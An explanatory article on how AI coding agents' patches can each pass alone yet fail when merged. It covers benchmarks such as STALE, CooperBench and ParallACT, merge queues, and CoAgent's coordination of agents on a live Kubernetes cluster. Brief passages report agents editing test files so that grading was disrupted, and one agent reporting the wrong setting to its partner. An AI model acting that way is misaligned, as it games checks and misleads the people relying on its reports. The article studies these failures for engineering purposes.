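Researchers have tested AI coding agents' patches first separately and then together, which nobody has reported doing for the November patches. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) starts with a service that reads and writes prices directly in a database.

One agent adds a *cache*, which keeps a copy of each price the service has read so that it doesn't have to look the price up again. The agent also makes the existing update function delete the old copy when it changes a price. Another agent, working from the same original code, adds a function that changes many prices at once by writing to the database. Each patch works alone, and the two merge without a conflict.

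| Step | Database | Cache | Service returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer looks up a price | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A bulk update lowers it | 80 | 100 | |
| The customer looks it up again | 80 | 100 | 100 |

The service must always return the current price, but the two patches together can violate this invariant. A careful reviewer of the bulk update would have found nothing wrong, because the code under review had no cache.

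This is much like write skew. Git, the usual version-control tool, merges two patches by comparing each with the version they both started from. Like a database under snapshot isolation, it compares the changes but not the assumptions behind them. Here, each patch broke an assumption the other agent had made. The caching agent assumed that only one function changed prices, and the other agent assumed that the service read prices straight from the database.

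### Textual, build and behavioural conflicts

Developers usually propose a patch as a *pull request*, which asks a project to merge the patch into its main version. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of conflict between pull requests, the last of which it calls semantic.

| Conflict | Example | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Textual | Both patches edit the same line, or one edits a file that the other deletes | Git stops the merge |
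| Build | One patch adds a required input to a function, and the other adds a call without it | The merged code doesn't compile |
| Behavioural | The cache and the bulk update | The merged code runs but gives a wrong result |

The line between build and behavioural conflicts depends on the programming language. Python doesn't check calls before a program starts, so a call with a missing input causes an error only when the program reaches it, which may be long after the merge.

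A textual conflict takes time to fix, but it is the least dangerous of the three because somebody has to resolve it before the merge can finish. Git can miss the other two. As the developer Hall (2026) writes in *AI agent collisions*, "A clean merge only proves Git could combine the files." Hall points out that giving each agent its own copy of the code doesn't help if the agents run their tests against the same database or regenerate the same file from different versions of its source.

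### Counting failures that only the combination causes

To measure these failures, Xia and colleagues built a benchmark called STALE. It runs one set of tests three times: on patch *A* alone, on patch *B* alone and on the merged code. If *F* stands for the set of tests that fail, the interference is

the number of tests in *F*(*A* and *B* merged) that are in neither *F*(*A*) nor *F*(*B*).

If the merged code fails five tests, and two of those already fail with *B* alone, the interference is three. Those three failures may come from a single defect, so the researchers also record whether there was any interference. They merge the exact patches they tested alone, because if the agents wrote the code again, a difference in results could come from chance variation between attempts.

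The first measurements of interference were much too high, for two reasons. Agents sometimes edited the test files, which disrupted the grading. The researchers also tested each patch alone on only its own task's tests, but tested the merged code on both tasks' tests. If *B* broke one of *A*'s tests by itself, the failure first showed up after the merge and looked like interference. Once the researchers discarded the agents' test edits and ran the full set of tests every time, nearly all the apparent interference disappeared. A development team could easily make the same mistake by testing each change only on the part of the program it was meant to affect, then blaming the combination for a fault in one patch.

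Taken literally, though, the corrected formula misses some real failures. A test of a feature that only *B* adds can never count, because it will fail with *A* alone. Any test that exposes the wrong price has to call the bulk update, which doesn't exist in the caching patch, so the price service would score zero. In STALE's controlled experiments, the tests call functions that only the agent's patch contains, so the rule there seems to require only that the agent's code pass alone and fail after the merge.

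### From one failure in 834 runs to 105 in 108

The simplest experiment used four small helper functions that the researchers had added to Django, a popular framework for building websites in Python. An agent wrote new functions that called the helpers. Meanwhile, a scripted patch changed up to four of them by renaming them, adding a required input or changing the type of result they returned. With renames and added inputs, an agent that couldn't see the scripted patch failed on every changed helper and on no others. An agent that saw the finished patch first had no failures. (With changed result types, even the agent that had seen the patch averaged 0.13 failures per run.)

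The researchers then described the scripted change to the agent in a message of about 130 *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process. Average interference across the three kinds of change fell from 2.50 tests to 0.04.

Xia and colleagues got a very different result from real project history. From 685 merged Django pull requests, they formed 4,262 pairs that edited at least one file in common. They kept the 417 pairs whose human patches merged cleanly and whose tests failed on the shared starting version but passed once the human patch was applied. A coding model of the GPT-5 class then solved the two tasks in each pair separately. One of the 834 runs showed interference, in a single test. A newer model, GPT-5.5, showed none in 72 runs on the most closely connected pairs.

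In the third experiment, the researchers applied the scripted changes to 12 existing Django helpers. One helper, `phone2numeric`, turns the letters in a phone number into digits. GPT-5.5 had to write a function that removes spaces and hyphens and then calls `phone2numeric`, but the scripted patch had renamed that helper, so the merged code stopped with an error. The researchers tested three kinds of change on each helper, with three attempts at each combination, and 105 of the 108 runs showed interference.

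When the agent received a message describing the change, 89 of the 108 runs succeeded. Some of the other 19 failed because the agent edited the helper when it should only have called it, which caused a textual conflict that Git reports. The success rate among patches that merged cleanly was 93%, which implies that 12 of the 19 failures were of this kind.

### Why the rates differ so much

In the third experiment, the researchers told the agent to use a particular helper and then broke that helper, so a failure rate near 100% is unsurprising. The result shows how easily patches can fail together once they depend on each other, and that a clean merge doesn't rule this out.

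The historical pairs had the opposite bias. Developers had already merged both human patches, so they had probably found and resolved any conflict between the two tasks during development or review. The selection also removed pairs whose human patches conflicted textually, about 36% of one batch. The interference formula may have lowered the count further. If the researchers applied it literally, a merge that broke one patch's new feature wouldn't have counted, because the tests for that feature already fail with the other patch alone.

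Neither rate is an estimate of how often agents' patches fail together in ordinary work, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge. That depends on how often one agent changes something another relies on, which neither experiment measured. Even a low rate could matter to a team with many agents because, as with large batches of security patches, the number of pairs grows faster than the number of patches. To measure the rate, researchers would need records of the patches agents write in parallel, captured before anyone reviews or repairs them. STALE also tests only two tasks at a time, so it can't detect a failure that occurs only when three patches are combined.

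### How often agents' pull requests overlap

Xu and colleagues studied how often coding agents work on the same project at the same time, using 33,596 pull requests that five agents opened in 2,807 public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. In 40.2% of the projects, at least two agent requests were open at once, and 79.4% of all requests overlapped with another agent request in the same project. These figures may overstate how much work was done in parallel, because a forgotten request that stays open for months overlaps with every request opened in that time.

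In 99.5% of overlapping pairs, both requests came from the same product. The other 0.5% involved two different products, such as Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, and came from 122 projects.

The researchers then tried to merge one overlapping pair from each of 747 projects, and could do so for 716. Git reported a textual conflict in 19.8% of same-agent pairs and 41.7% of cross-agent pairs. The two groups came from different projects, so the higher cross-agent rate doesn't necessarily mean that different products work together badly. Projects that use several products may be busier, or may have more people giving agents instructions without consulting each other.

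In about 42% of the conflicts that Git reported, either one agent had deleted a file that the other had edited, or both had created a file with the same name but different contents. Most of the conflicting files (84.4%) contained program code rather than settings or lists of dependencies.

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AGENTICFLICT*, compared agents' pull requests with the main version of each project instead of with each other. They simulated merging 107,026 unmerged pull requests, and 27.67% conflicted.

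| Agent | Pull requests | Textual conflict with the main version |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 16,954 | 15.24% |
| Cursor | 7,196 | 19.75% |
| Devin | 8,241 | 22.85% |
| Claude Code | 779 | 25.93% |
| OpenAI Codex | 73,856 | 31.85% |

The table doesn't rank how well the agents cooperate. It doesn't adjust for patch size, and larger patches conflict more often, at about 10% for patches of around two lines and nearly 30% for patches of around 25. The conflicting edits in the main version could come from people as well as agents. Leaving out merged requests probably also raises the rates, since a conflict is one reason a request might remain unmerged.

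Both studies count only textual conflicts, so they don't measure how often failures like the one in the price service occur, but they show that agents' patches often overlap in time and change the same code. Most of the data in both studies is from 2025, when the agents were much weaker.

### Two agents with one feature each

Benchmarks can go further than Git by running the merged code. In *CooperBench* (2026), Khatua, Zhu and colleagues built 652 tasks from 12 open-source projects in four programming languages. Each task has two features, such as two new options for the same function, and each agent implements one. The agents work on separate copies of the code and can send each other messages, but neither sees the other's instructions. A task counts as solved only if the merged code passes both features' tests. The researchers had written a joint solution for every group of features, so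 every task was solvable.

GPT-5 solved 315 of the 652 tasks when one agent wrote both features and 183 when two agents did. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number fell from 307 to 168. In a test with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

These totals include failures unrelated to the combination, because a pair can fail when one agent writes a bad patch. The later conference version addresses this by looking at tasks where each agent could write its own feature. Even on those tasks, Khatua and colleagues found that the best models failed about half the time when working in pairs. Pairs of human developers under the same restrictions solved nine tasks out of ten, so dividing the work doesn't by itself explain the agents' result.

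In several of the failures, the patches merged without conflicts. In one, two agents agreed that the program should rotate a photograph before cropping it, but the rotation was missing from the merged code and the image came out with its width and height swapped. In another, the agents sent no messages, and the combined program couldn't start because two of its files each needed the other to load first.

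Newer models have narrowed the gap, at least in some set-ups. In a repeat of the test with GPT-5.5, CooperBench (2026) reported that one agent solved 56% of tasks and two agents with a shared Git repository solved 51%. In nearly a third of the paired runs, the agents copied each other's work until both had the same patch, which contained only one of the features. When a lead agent had to combine the patches and rerun the tests, the team solved 61%, more than the single agent. This typically took the lead agent about two extra minutes after the other had finished.

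The benchmark contains some broken tasks, which lower every score. *Relic* (2026) removed them, leaving 469, and recalculated the published results as 59.1% for the best pair of equals and 74.4% for the best team with a lead. Relic is a system in which agents turn repeated problems into rules that software enforces. In one of its software projects, the agents adopted a rule that anyone approving a change to a shared interface had to check it against the written specification and provide current test results. Relic solved 79.1% of the 469 tasks. On a subset of 47 tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, a single agent solved 26, an ordinary pair 13 and Relic 28. The sample is small, but it suggests that the large gap between a single agent and an ordinary pair hadn't disappeared for every model.

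### Passing your own tests is not enough

The most direct evidence about approval comes from ParallACT, a November 2026 benchmark. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes two developers who each give an agent a task without knowing about the other. For instance, one wants a list sorted ignoring capitalization, and the other wants the option to sort it in reverse. Both requests require changing the same line, but a single solution can satisfy both.

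A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests solved 62% of such tasks, while two agents unaware of each other solved 16%. On tasks that required two pieces of new code to fit together, the rates were 86% and 57%. The researchers kept only tasks where simply combining two correct solutions fails, or where neither solution is enough alone, so these rates don't measure prevalence either.

The researchers also let the agents debug their code against the tests that would grade it. On tasks where the requests collided, one agent with both sets of tests solved 98%, while two agents, each with its own tests, solved 38%. An approval check that ran each patch's tests separately would therefore often have approved two patches that failed when combined.

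Most of these collisions were easy to notice. In 58% of failures on the colliding tasks, each patch passed its own tests but no combination of the two passed, and 98% of those cases produced a textual conflict. The tasks that required new code to fit together were riskier because in 53% of their failures, the patches merged cleanly but were inconsistent in a name, a function's inputs or the form of some data.

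### Messages, hand-offs and later repairs

In STALE, a short message prevented most failures, but it accurately described a finished change, and agents at work don't send each other messages like that. In CooperBench, messages reduced textual conflicts without increasing success. Two agents adding options to the same function exchanged more than 3,000 words, mostly about who would edit which lines. They never settled whether one option should be on or off by default, and one of them reported the wrong setting. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures and attributed 42% of them to agents that had been told what their partner was doing but didn't account for it.

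ParallACT gave similar results. Telling Opus 4.8 agents that another agent existed, or letting them exchange messages, raised success on colliding tasks from 16% to between 20% and 32%, depending on the method. Letting one agent finish before the other started raised it to 54%, with almost the same number of tokens. This hand-off resembles running transactions one at a time, because the second agent works from the first one's finished code rather than an old snapshot.

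Taking turns doesn't give coding agents the same guarantee, however. The doctors' program always preserves the rule that somebody must be on call, but a coding agent may undo earlier work. On colliding tasks, the second agent overwrote much of the first one's code in 23% of hand-offs. Across the benchmark, showing agents the history of edits doubled the rate from 15% to 30%, apparently because they often took the other agent's edits for mistaken attempts at their own task. Taking turns is also slow. If 100 agents each needed ten minutes, the last would finish after almost 17 hours.

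Repairing the merged code is difficult without knowing what it should do. *The Specification Gap* (2026) describes two agents that stored the same student records differently, one as a list and the other as a table indexed by key. When a model merged their code using the full specification, the result passed 30 of 31 tests. When the model had only the functions' names and inputs, plus an accurate report of the conflicts, the result passed two. This is a single program, but it suggests that finding conflicts may not be enough to fix them.

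### Keeping agents out of each other's files

Of 14 developers interviewed for *ParallelPilot* (2026), 11 tried to avoid the problem by splitting their code and tasks so that parallel agents wouldn't touch each other's output.

Some models produce conflicting patches without being told to. In an Anthropic experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a browser-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own computer, and all of them shared a discussion forum and a code repository. The groups of 80 opened 876 pull requests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but merged few of them. The requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

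Agents using Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, but mainly because they rarely worked on the same files. Anthropic measured this by calculating how much of the code in the files each agent worked on was written by other agents. A score near zero means an agent kept almost entirely to its own files. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 both shared files to a fair degree and merged most of its requests.

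The share of merged requests doesn't measure whether the combined game worked well, and all the games were poor. Separate files prevent most textual conflicts, but the service would still return 100 if the cache and the bulk update were in different files. An approver who saw two clean merges with no file in common would have even less reason to suspect a problem, unless a merge queue or similar check tested the combined code first. Hall suggests dividing work by interface instead of by file, with one agent in charge of how a function behaves and the others waiting until that is settled. In the price service, one agent would be in charge of every function that reads or changes a price.

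## Merge queues: testing changes in combination before they land

A merge queue catches patches that fail together by testing the combined code before it becomes the main version. In ordinary review, someone approves a patch, and Git later merges it into a main version that may have changed since the approval. With a queue, approval applies to the whole program as it will exist once the patch *lands*, or enters the main version.

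In the notation used earlier, a queue with *A* ahead of *B* tests *B*(*A*(*s*)) instead of *B*(*s*).

### How a queue handles four changes

The simplest queue repeats four steps:

1. Take the next change.
2. Apply it to the main version plus everything ahead of it in the queue. If Git reports a textual conflict, reject the change.
3. Build the result and run the tests.
4. If the tests pass, make that exact result the new main version. If they fail, reject the change and leave the main version alone.

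Suppose four changes to the price service are waiting in the merge queue. *A* corrects a spelling mistake, *B* adds the cache, *C* replaces a logo and *D* adds the bulk update. Each passes its tests alone. *D*'s tests include one that looks up a price, lowers it with the bulk update and looks it up again.

| Turn | Version tested | Result | Main version afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | Main + *A* | Pass | Main + *A* |
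| *B* | Main + *A* + *B* | Pass | Main + *A* + *B* |
| *C* | Main + *A* + *B* + *C* | Pass | Main + *A* + *B* + *C* |
| *D* | Main + *A* + *B* + *C* + *D* | Fail: returns 100 instead of 80 | Main + *A* + *B* + *C* |

The agent that wrote *D* can now see the cache and the failing test, so it can make the bulk update delete old cached copies and then resubmit *D* to the queue. If *D* had been ahead of *B*, the queue would have rejected the cache instead, so a rejection doesn't mean that the rejected change is the faulty one.

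If the first version of main passes the tests and every change lands through the queue, every later version passes too. Serializable transactions give a similar guarantee, but only if each transaction preserves the invariant from every valid state. A queued patch only has to work on the version it will land on, because the queue tests the patch on that version.

The queue also avoids having to test every combination of changes. Telephone engineers faced that problem because subscribers can switch on any set of features, but a program has one main version at a time, so *n* changes need *n* test runs. The queue would catch three patches that fail only when all three are combined, just as it caught *B* and *D*.

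### The cost of waiting in line

If a test run takes 30 minutes, a queue that tests one change at a time can land 48 changes a day. That is plenty for a small team, but Anthropic (2026) reported in an October engineering post that its daily merges had grown from an average of about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September. At 30,000 a day, 625 new changes would arrive during each test run, and the queue could land only one of them.

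The September figure looks more like a peak than a monthly average. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes the company's chart, which shows about 1,000 merges per weekday in January, about 17,000 in early September and a high of 30,401 on 9 September. Even 17,000 a day is over 350 times what the simple queue can handle.

#### Batching

A merge queue can save time by testing several changes in a single run. With the four changes above, the queue would first test all of them together, and that run would fail. It would then test *A* and *B*, which pass and land, and after that *C* on top of them, which also passes and lands. Because the version with all four has already failed, the queue can reject *D* without another run. This takes three runs instead of four.

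Programmers call this repeated halving *bisection*, and it saves many more runs in larger batches. Seven runs are enough to find one bad change among 64, and a batch with no bad change needs only one.

Large batches often fail, though. If each change independently has a 1% chance of failing, a batch of 64 passes about 53% of the time and a batch of 625 about 0.2% of the time. Batching can also hide a broken version. If *C* had broken something that *D* repaired, the batch would pass, and the failure would appear only if somebody later removed *D*.

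#### Speculative testing

A queue can also start testing a change before the changes ahead of it have landed or been rejected. It could test *A*, *A* + *B*, *A* + *B* + *C* and *A* + *B* + *C* + *D* at the same time on separate machines. After 30 minutes, it would land the first three changes and reject *D*, whereas the simple queue would take two hours.

This works as long as the early changes pass. If *A* fails, the other three runs are useless because they all include *A*. To cover every outcome, the queue would have to test *B* with and without *A*, *C* with each of the four possible outcomes for *A* and *B*, and so on. That takes 15 runs for four changes and 1,023 for ten.

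Uber's *SubmitQueue*, described by its engineers in a 2019 paper, is a merge queue that tests only the more likely outcomes. Its code is public. A model trained on past changes estimates how likely each change is to pass and how likely it is to conflict with others. The queue uses these estimates to choose which combinations of changes to test, and it stops a test run when another result rules out the combination being tested. By 2019, SubmitQueue had been in use for over a year and could handle thousands of changes a day.

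A wrong estimate in this design wastes machine time but can't cause an untested version to land, because a change still needs a passing run on the version it will create. Prediction is therefore much safer here than in an approval check that skips the test whenever a model rates a change as low risk.

#### Letting unrelated changes pass each other

SubmitQueue also works out which changes could affect each other. Large projects usually have a build system that records which parts of the code use which other parts. If one change affects only the payroll program and another affects only the price service, they can land in either order without waiting for each other. The cache and the bulk update both affect the price service, so they would stay in the same line even if they edited different files.

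Together, the three methods can plausibly reach the rate Anthropic needs. If 30,000 daily changes divide evenly into 100 unrelated groups, each group receives about six changes per 30-minute run. With a 1% failure rate per change, a batch of six passes 94% of the time. The even division is optimistic because many programs rely on the same core libraries, and a change to one of those libraries has to wait for, or hold up, changes to everything that uses it.

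The record of dependencies must also be complete. Two programs that never call each other may still read and write the same database table, and a build system would not normally record that connection. A queue would then let changes to these programs land in either order and might never test the changes together.

### What Anthropic rebuilt

Every test run needs a fresh copy of the code, and at Anthropic's scale the copying itself became a problem. The company keeps its code in a single repository with almost 100 gigabytes of history. A compressed working copy is over 25 gigabytes, and automated tests made about 25 million copies a day. Rojas (2026), in *An AI lab's code merges jumped from 2,500 a day last spring*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that downloading every copy in full would have meant over 600 petabytes (600 million gigabytes) of traffic a day.

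Anthropic avoided most of this traffic with partial copies, hundreds of internal mirrors and ready-made snapshots. But as merging sped up, the snapshots fell further behind the main version, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic Scion* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum.

A team of seven then built a replacement for Git called Scion and moved the whole repository to it within five months. Git normally gives each user a full copy of the project and its history. Scion keeps the history on central servers, which also carry out merges, and sends each machine only the files it needs. It stores a change as a list of altered files, so the work needed for a merge depends on the size of the change, not the size of the repository. Meta's earlier system Mononoke recorded changes in the same way. In *More on Anthropic's Scion ripping off Mononoke*, sunshowers (2026), who worked on Mononoke,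 accuses Anthropic of copying the design. Anthropic expanded its credits to earlier projects two days after publishing its own post.

Scion needs a constant connection to its servers. InfoQ's *How Anthropic Redesigned Source Control for AI-Driven Development* (2026) describes giving up offline work as a deliberate tradeoff. The loss matters little when most users are agents that are always online. Anthropic reports that Scion needs 200 times less processing power and memory than its Git mirrors did, and that test jobs copy code about 100 times faster.

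Anthropic also built a code review tool called Antique and new ways to land large amounts of reviewed code. The published figures include no failure rates, so they don't show how often merged changes broke each other.

Faster copying doesn't shorten the tests, and Rojas reports that the bottleneck has moved to building and testing. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that automated jobs grew 25-fold in six months. The company runs only the tests that a change could affect, and it patched the service that selects them three times before finding a lasting solution. Selecting tests saves a lot of machine time, but it relies on the same kind of dependency record as letting changes pass each other in the queue. If the record omits a connection, the queue may skip a test that would have failed.

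Google reached a similar limit years before coding agents existed. In *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing*, Memon, Gao and colleagues (2017) reported that the company couldn't run its full tests on each change individually, even with enormous resources. Google runs many tests after changes have landed, and *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* describes a system that predicts which of them will reveal new failures, so those can run first. Testing after landing is faster than a strict queue, but the main version can be broken for a while, and other developers may build on it in the meantime. The approach suits code because a team can usually undo a bad patch.

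### Choosing which pairs to check first

Another way to save effort is to look for likely conflicts before changes reach the queue. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) studies how to rank pairs of agents' pull requests with the riskiest first.

Checking only pairs of pull requests that edit the same file would have missed 79 of the 167 textual conflicts in a sample of 715 pairs. This is because a pull request lists the files its author changed since starting work, while Git compares both branches with their last common version. Suppose one agent starts on Monday and edits the payments file. Somebody else changes that file in the main version on Wednesday, and on Thursday a second agent starts from the new version and edits only the search page. The two agents' lists have no file in common,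 but the second agent's branch contains Wednesday's change, which conflicts with the first agent's edit.

In this example, the first agent's patch would conflict with the main version even if the second agent didn't exist. Subramanian and colleagues couldn't determine how many of the 79 were like this, because their data didn't include the main version from that time.

One study trained simple models to rank pairs of requests by how likely they were to conflict, using the files in each request and the history of its branch, such as its age and how far it had fallen behind. It tested the models on 497 pairs from other projects, of which 117 conflicted. Checking the top-ranked tenth of pairs found about a third of the conflicts, checking the top third found 81–83%, and checking the top half found 97%. Checking a third of the pairs in random order would find about a third of the conflicts.

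For textual conflicts, the ranking is hardly worth using. Git's own check took a median of 0.02 seconds, and Subramanian and colleagues recommend running it on every pair when it is that fast. At that speed, checking all 450 million pairs among 30,000 changes would take about 104 processor-days. Running a 30-minute test on each pair would take more than 25,000 years, so ranking could help most with behavioural conflicts, though the study didn't test that. A patch's age and file list may predict textual conflicts well without showing that one agent added a cache.

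A queue could use such a ranking to keep likely conflicts out of the same batch, but it shouldn't skip a test because of a low score. Subramanian and colleagues argue that heuristics should be used to schedule the checks that provide guarantees, not to replace them.

They also simulated delaying an agent's work when it seemed likely to touch the same files as work already in progress. In the simulation, which used records from 97 projects, making agents take turns removed every overlap but made the typical project take 167% longer. Delaying only the work that a model flagged removed about 92% of overlaps and made the typical project take 65% longer. The simulation assumed that a delayed agent would write the same patch in the same time, although an agent that starts later could see the finished work and write something different.

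### What the tests miss

A queue can find a failure only if some test detects it. The queue rejected *D* because its test looked up the price both before and after the bulk update. The first lookup put the old price in the cache. Without it, the test would have found the cache empty, read 80 from the database and passed, and both patches would have landed. The agent that wrote the bulk update had no cache in its copy of the code, so it had little reason to include the first lookup.

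A better test would run random sequences of lookups and updates and compare every answer with the database. It would check the invariant itself, so its author wouldn't need to know that a cache exists.

Unreliable tests also weaken the queue. If a program has 1,000 tests and each fails by chance once in 10,000 runs, nearly 10% of runs will fail even when the code is correct. Danjou warns in *Your CI Pipeline Wasn't Built for This* that a queue with noisy tests may block good code, or may let in bad code because people have learned to ignore failures. Automatic retries can also let in bad code. If the queue allows three attempts, a bug that makes a test fail half the time will get through 87.5% of the time.

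The queue also reruns the tests without repeating the human review. A reviewer may have approved a patch because it suited Monday's version of the program, and nobody looks at it again when it is merged into Thursday's.

### Proving that a merge is safe

A proof can cover every input, including the ones no tester thought of. *Verifying Semantic Conflict-Freedom in Three-Way Program Merges* (2018) applies this idea to merged code. Let *O* be the original program, *A* and *B* the two edited versions and *M* the merged version. The merge is free of semantic conflict if, for every input and every output value:

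- where *A* differs from *O*, *M* gives the same value as *A*;
- where *B* differs from *O*, *M* gives the same value as *B*;
- where neither differs from *O*, *M* gives the same value as *O*.

By this definition, the price service has a conflict. With only the bulk update added, a lookup after the update returns 80. The original program couldn't do this because it had no bulk update, so the merged program should return 80 too, but it returns 100. Attempting a proof would expose this even if no one had written the right test.

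The method compares the versions by combining their edited parts into a *product program*, which runs them side by side so that a prover can relate their results. For code that all the versions share, it uses a simpler analysis of which values depend on which. The method proved many real merges safe and found problems in some merges that ordinary text-based tools had produced.

The definition is sometimes too strict. If a book costs 100 and one patch adds a delivery fee of 10 while another applies a discount of 10, the merged program would have to return both 110 and 90 under this definition. The method would report a conflict even if the developers wanted both changes and a price of 100.

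The definition can also be too weak. If the two doctors' requests are edits to a rota, one takes Alice off call and the other takes Bob off call. The merged rota matches each edit wherever that edit changed something, so it satisfies the definition, but nobody is on call. Proving that a merge keeps both authors' changes doesn't prove the invariant, which somebody still has to write down.

### A state that can be copied and thrown away

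A merge queue also needs a state that it can copy, try out and discard. Code is well suited to this. The version that returned the wrong price existed only on test machines, and deleting it harmed nobody. A queue can't try out a payment to a supplier in the same way, because the money is gone once the supplier has it. A team can test changes on a copy of a customer database, but the copy won't include the customers, who will keep placing orders in the real one.

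The main version also doesn't change while a test runs, as long as only the queue can change it. If other agents or outside events can change the state during those 30 minutes, a passing result may be out of date by the time it arrives, as the slow Enactor's check was at AWS.

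## Two agents changing the same live system

A merge queue needs a disposable copy of the system to test, which a system already serving customers rarely has. An agent's change to such a system usually takes effect at once. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which two agents each completed their task on a running cluster but left a fault that wouldn't have occurred if they had taken turns.

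The cluster was a group of services managed by Kubernetes, a common tool for running software across many computers. In Kubernetes, an *image* is a packaged version of a program, and a *deployment* specifies which image to run and how many copies. A faulty update had put a bad image into three deployments, including one called geo. Agent A had to find every affected deployment and restore the right image. Agent B had to prepare a *canary* for geo, a second deployment that would later receive a small share of live traffic as a test. Its instructions were to read geo's current image and use it for the canary.

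| Time | Agent A (repair) | Agent B (canary) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Lists the deployments and finds three with the bad image | |
| 4.5 s | | Reads geo's image, which is still the bad one |
| 6.1 s | | Creates the canary with that image |
| 8.2 s | Restores the right image in the three deployments | |

Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the bad image. A's final check listed the canary, but A decided it was outside the incident. No alarm went off because the canary had no running copies yet. The fault would have appeared only when the next release sent customers to it.

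If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had finished first, A would have found the canary as a fourth bad deployment and repaired it. Neither order produces the actual end state. As with the two doctors, two read-write arrows form a cycle. A must come before B because A's list did not include the canary, and B must come before A because B read the old image.

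The changes also fit the definition of jointly unsafe if the invariant is that a canary has the same image as the service it copies. A's three repairs alone preserve it, since there is no canary without B. B's new deployment alone also preserves it, because geo and the canary both have the bad image. Together, the changes break it, because geo ends up with the right image and the canary with the bad one.

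Checking each action against current data just before it took effect wouldn't have helped. When B created the canary, geo still had the bad image, so B's information was up to date. When A repaired the three deployments, all three still needed repair. Lyu and colleagues conclude that a stronger model would have acted no differently. This is true of every step except possibly the last, when A saw the canary and could have looked at its image.

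### Why separate objects don't help

A common precaution is to give each agent its own objects to change, as the developers who split up their files did. The two agents here followed that rule, since A changed only existing deployments and B only created a new one. The problem came from what they read, which the rule doesn't restrict.

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives a simpler example with money. A team has spent 9 of its 10 credits for the day, and two agents each transfer 1 credit. The transfers have no account in common, and either one alone would stay within the limit, but together they bring the team's spending to 11. Peng and Wu point out that waiting for a person to approve a transfer makes the problem worse, since other agents can use up the budget in the meantime. The system has to either recheck the budget when the person answers or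 reserve the money while they decide.

Detecting these conflicts requires tracking what each agent read as well as what it changed. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) recommends that agents declare both for each task, or that the software coordinating them work both out. In its example, one agent removes a definition from a program because nothing refers to it, while another agent sees the definition and adds a reference to it.

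### Why locking and retrying suit agents badly

Databases solve this problem with locks, or by checking at the end of a transaction whether the data it read is out of date and retrying if so. Both methods are designed for short transactions. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that a language model takes seconds or minutes to decide on an action that a tool then carries out in milliseconds. An agent that holds locks while it thinks can block everyone else for most of its task.

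Agents also read far more than they need. They search whole code repositories or list everything in a cluster before they start, and each item they read must then be locked or rechecked. Lyu and colleagues ran the canary case again with locks, and both agents began by reading widely and locking what they had read. B couldn't create the canary because A had locked the list of deployments, and A couldn't repair geo because B had locked geo's image. After about 16 seconds, the software broke the deadlock by aborting B, which had to wait for A to finish and then redo everything.

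With retries instead of locks, B finished its work before learning that the work was out of date. B had surveyed the whole cluster at the start, so each of A's three repairs changed something B had read. B discarded about 32 seconds of work, although only the image in one deployment was wrong.

A more basic difficulty is that changes to a live system are hard to hold back or undo. Optimistic concurrency control normally keeps a transaction's writes in a private buffer until they pass the check, but an agent debugging a cluster has to apply a change to see whether it works. Locking needs no buffer, but breaking a deadlock means aborting an agent and reversing whatever it has already done. A database can do this automatically, but a cluster or another company's service generally has no function for it.

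### How CoAgent coordinates the agents

CoAgent lets agents work at the same time and relies on them to repair their own plans. It sits between the agents and their tools, so every action passes through it, and it follows four rules:

1. When the agents start, CoAgent puts them in a fixed order. The result should be the same as if they had worked one at a time in that order.
2. When an agent reads something, it sees changes by agents before it in the order and none by agents after it.
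3. When an agent changes something that a later agent has already read, CoAgent sends the later agent a notice. That agent decides whether the change affects its plan, and if so, it redoes only the affected steps.
4. When changes to the same item arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes the ones that came too soon and applies them again in the right order.

In the canary case, A came before B. A repaired geo 15.7 seconds into the run, after B had read the old image, so CoAgent sent B a notice with the new value. B read geo again, saw that only the canary's image was wrong, and fixed it with one command. B finished the repair 6.4 seconds after A's change and kept the rest of its work. If B had come first, A would have received a notice about the new canary and could have added it to its list of repairs.

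The fixed order is necessary because agents that rely on notices alone may never finish. Suppose the settings *x* and *y* both start at 8. One agent has to set *x* to half of *y*, and the other has to set *y* to half of *x*. If each agent corrects its value whenever the other changes, both values keep shrinking and neither agent finishes. If the agent that sets *x* comes first in the order, it sets *x* to 4 and ignores later changes to *y*. The other agent then sets *y* to 2 and stops.

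The fourth rule matters when one change builds on another. Suppose geo runs two copies, Agent 1 has to set the number to five, and Agent 2, which is later in the order, has to add one. If Agent 2 acts first, geo has three copies. When Agent 1's change arrives, CoAgent removes the extra copy, sets the number to five and adds one again, which gives six. If Agent 2 had instead set the number to eight, CoAgent would record Agent 1's change and leave the number at eight, because applying the two changes in order would also give eight.

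Notices also have to arrive in time. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that starts on a plan before another agent's correction reaches it. CoAgent delivers each notice before the receiving agent's next action, and no agent can finish until it has dealt with its notices.

### Results, and what depends on the agent's judgment

Lyu and colleagues compared five methods on ten pairs of tasks, half of them office work and half repairs to a Kubernetes cluster. They took one task in each pair from an existing benchmark and designed the other to conflict with it. They ran each method ten times on each pair, using a cheap model, DeepSeek v4 flash.

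| Method | Canary case | Canary's final image | Average speed on ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Right | 1.00 |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | Wrong | About 1.5 |
| Locking | 53.1 s | Right | 1.04 |
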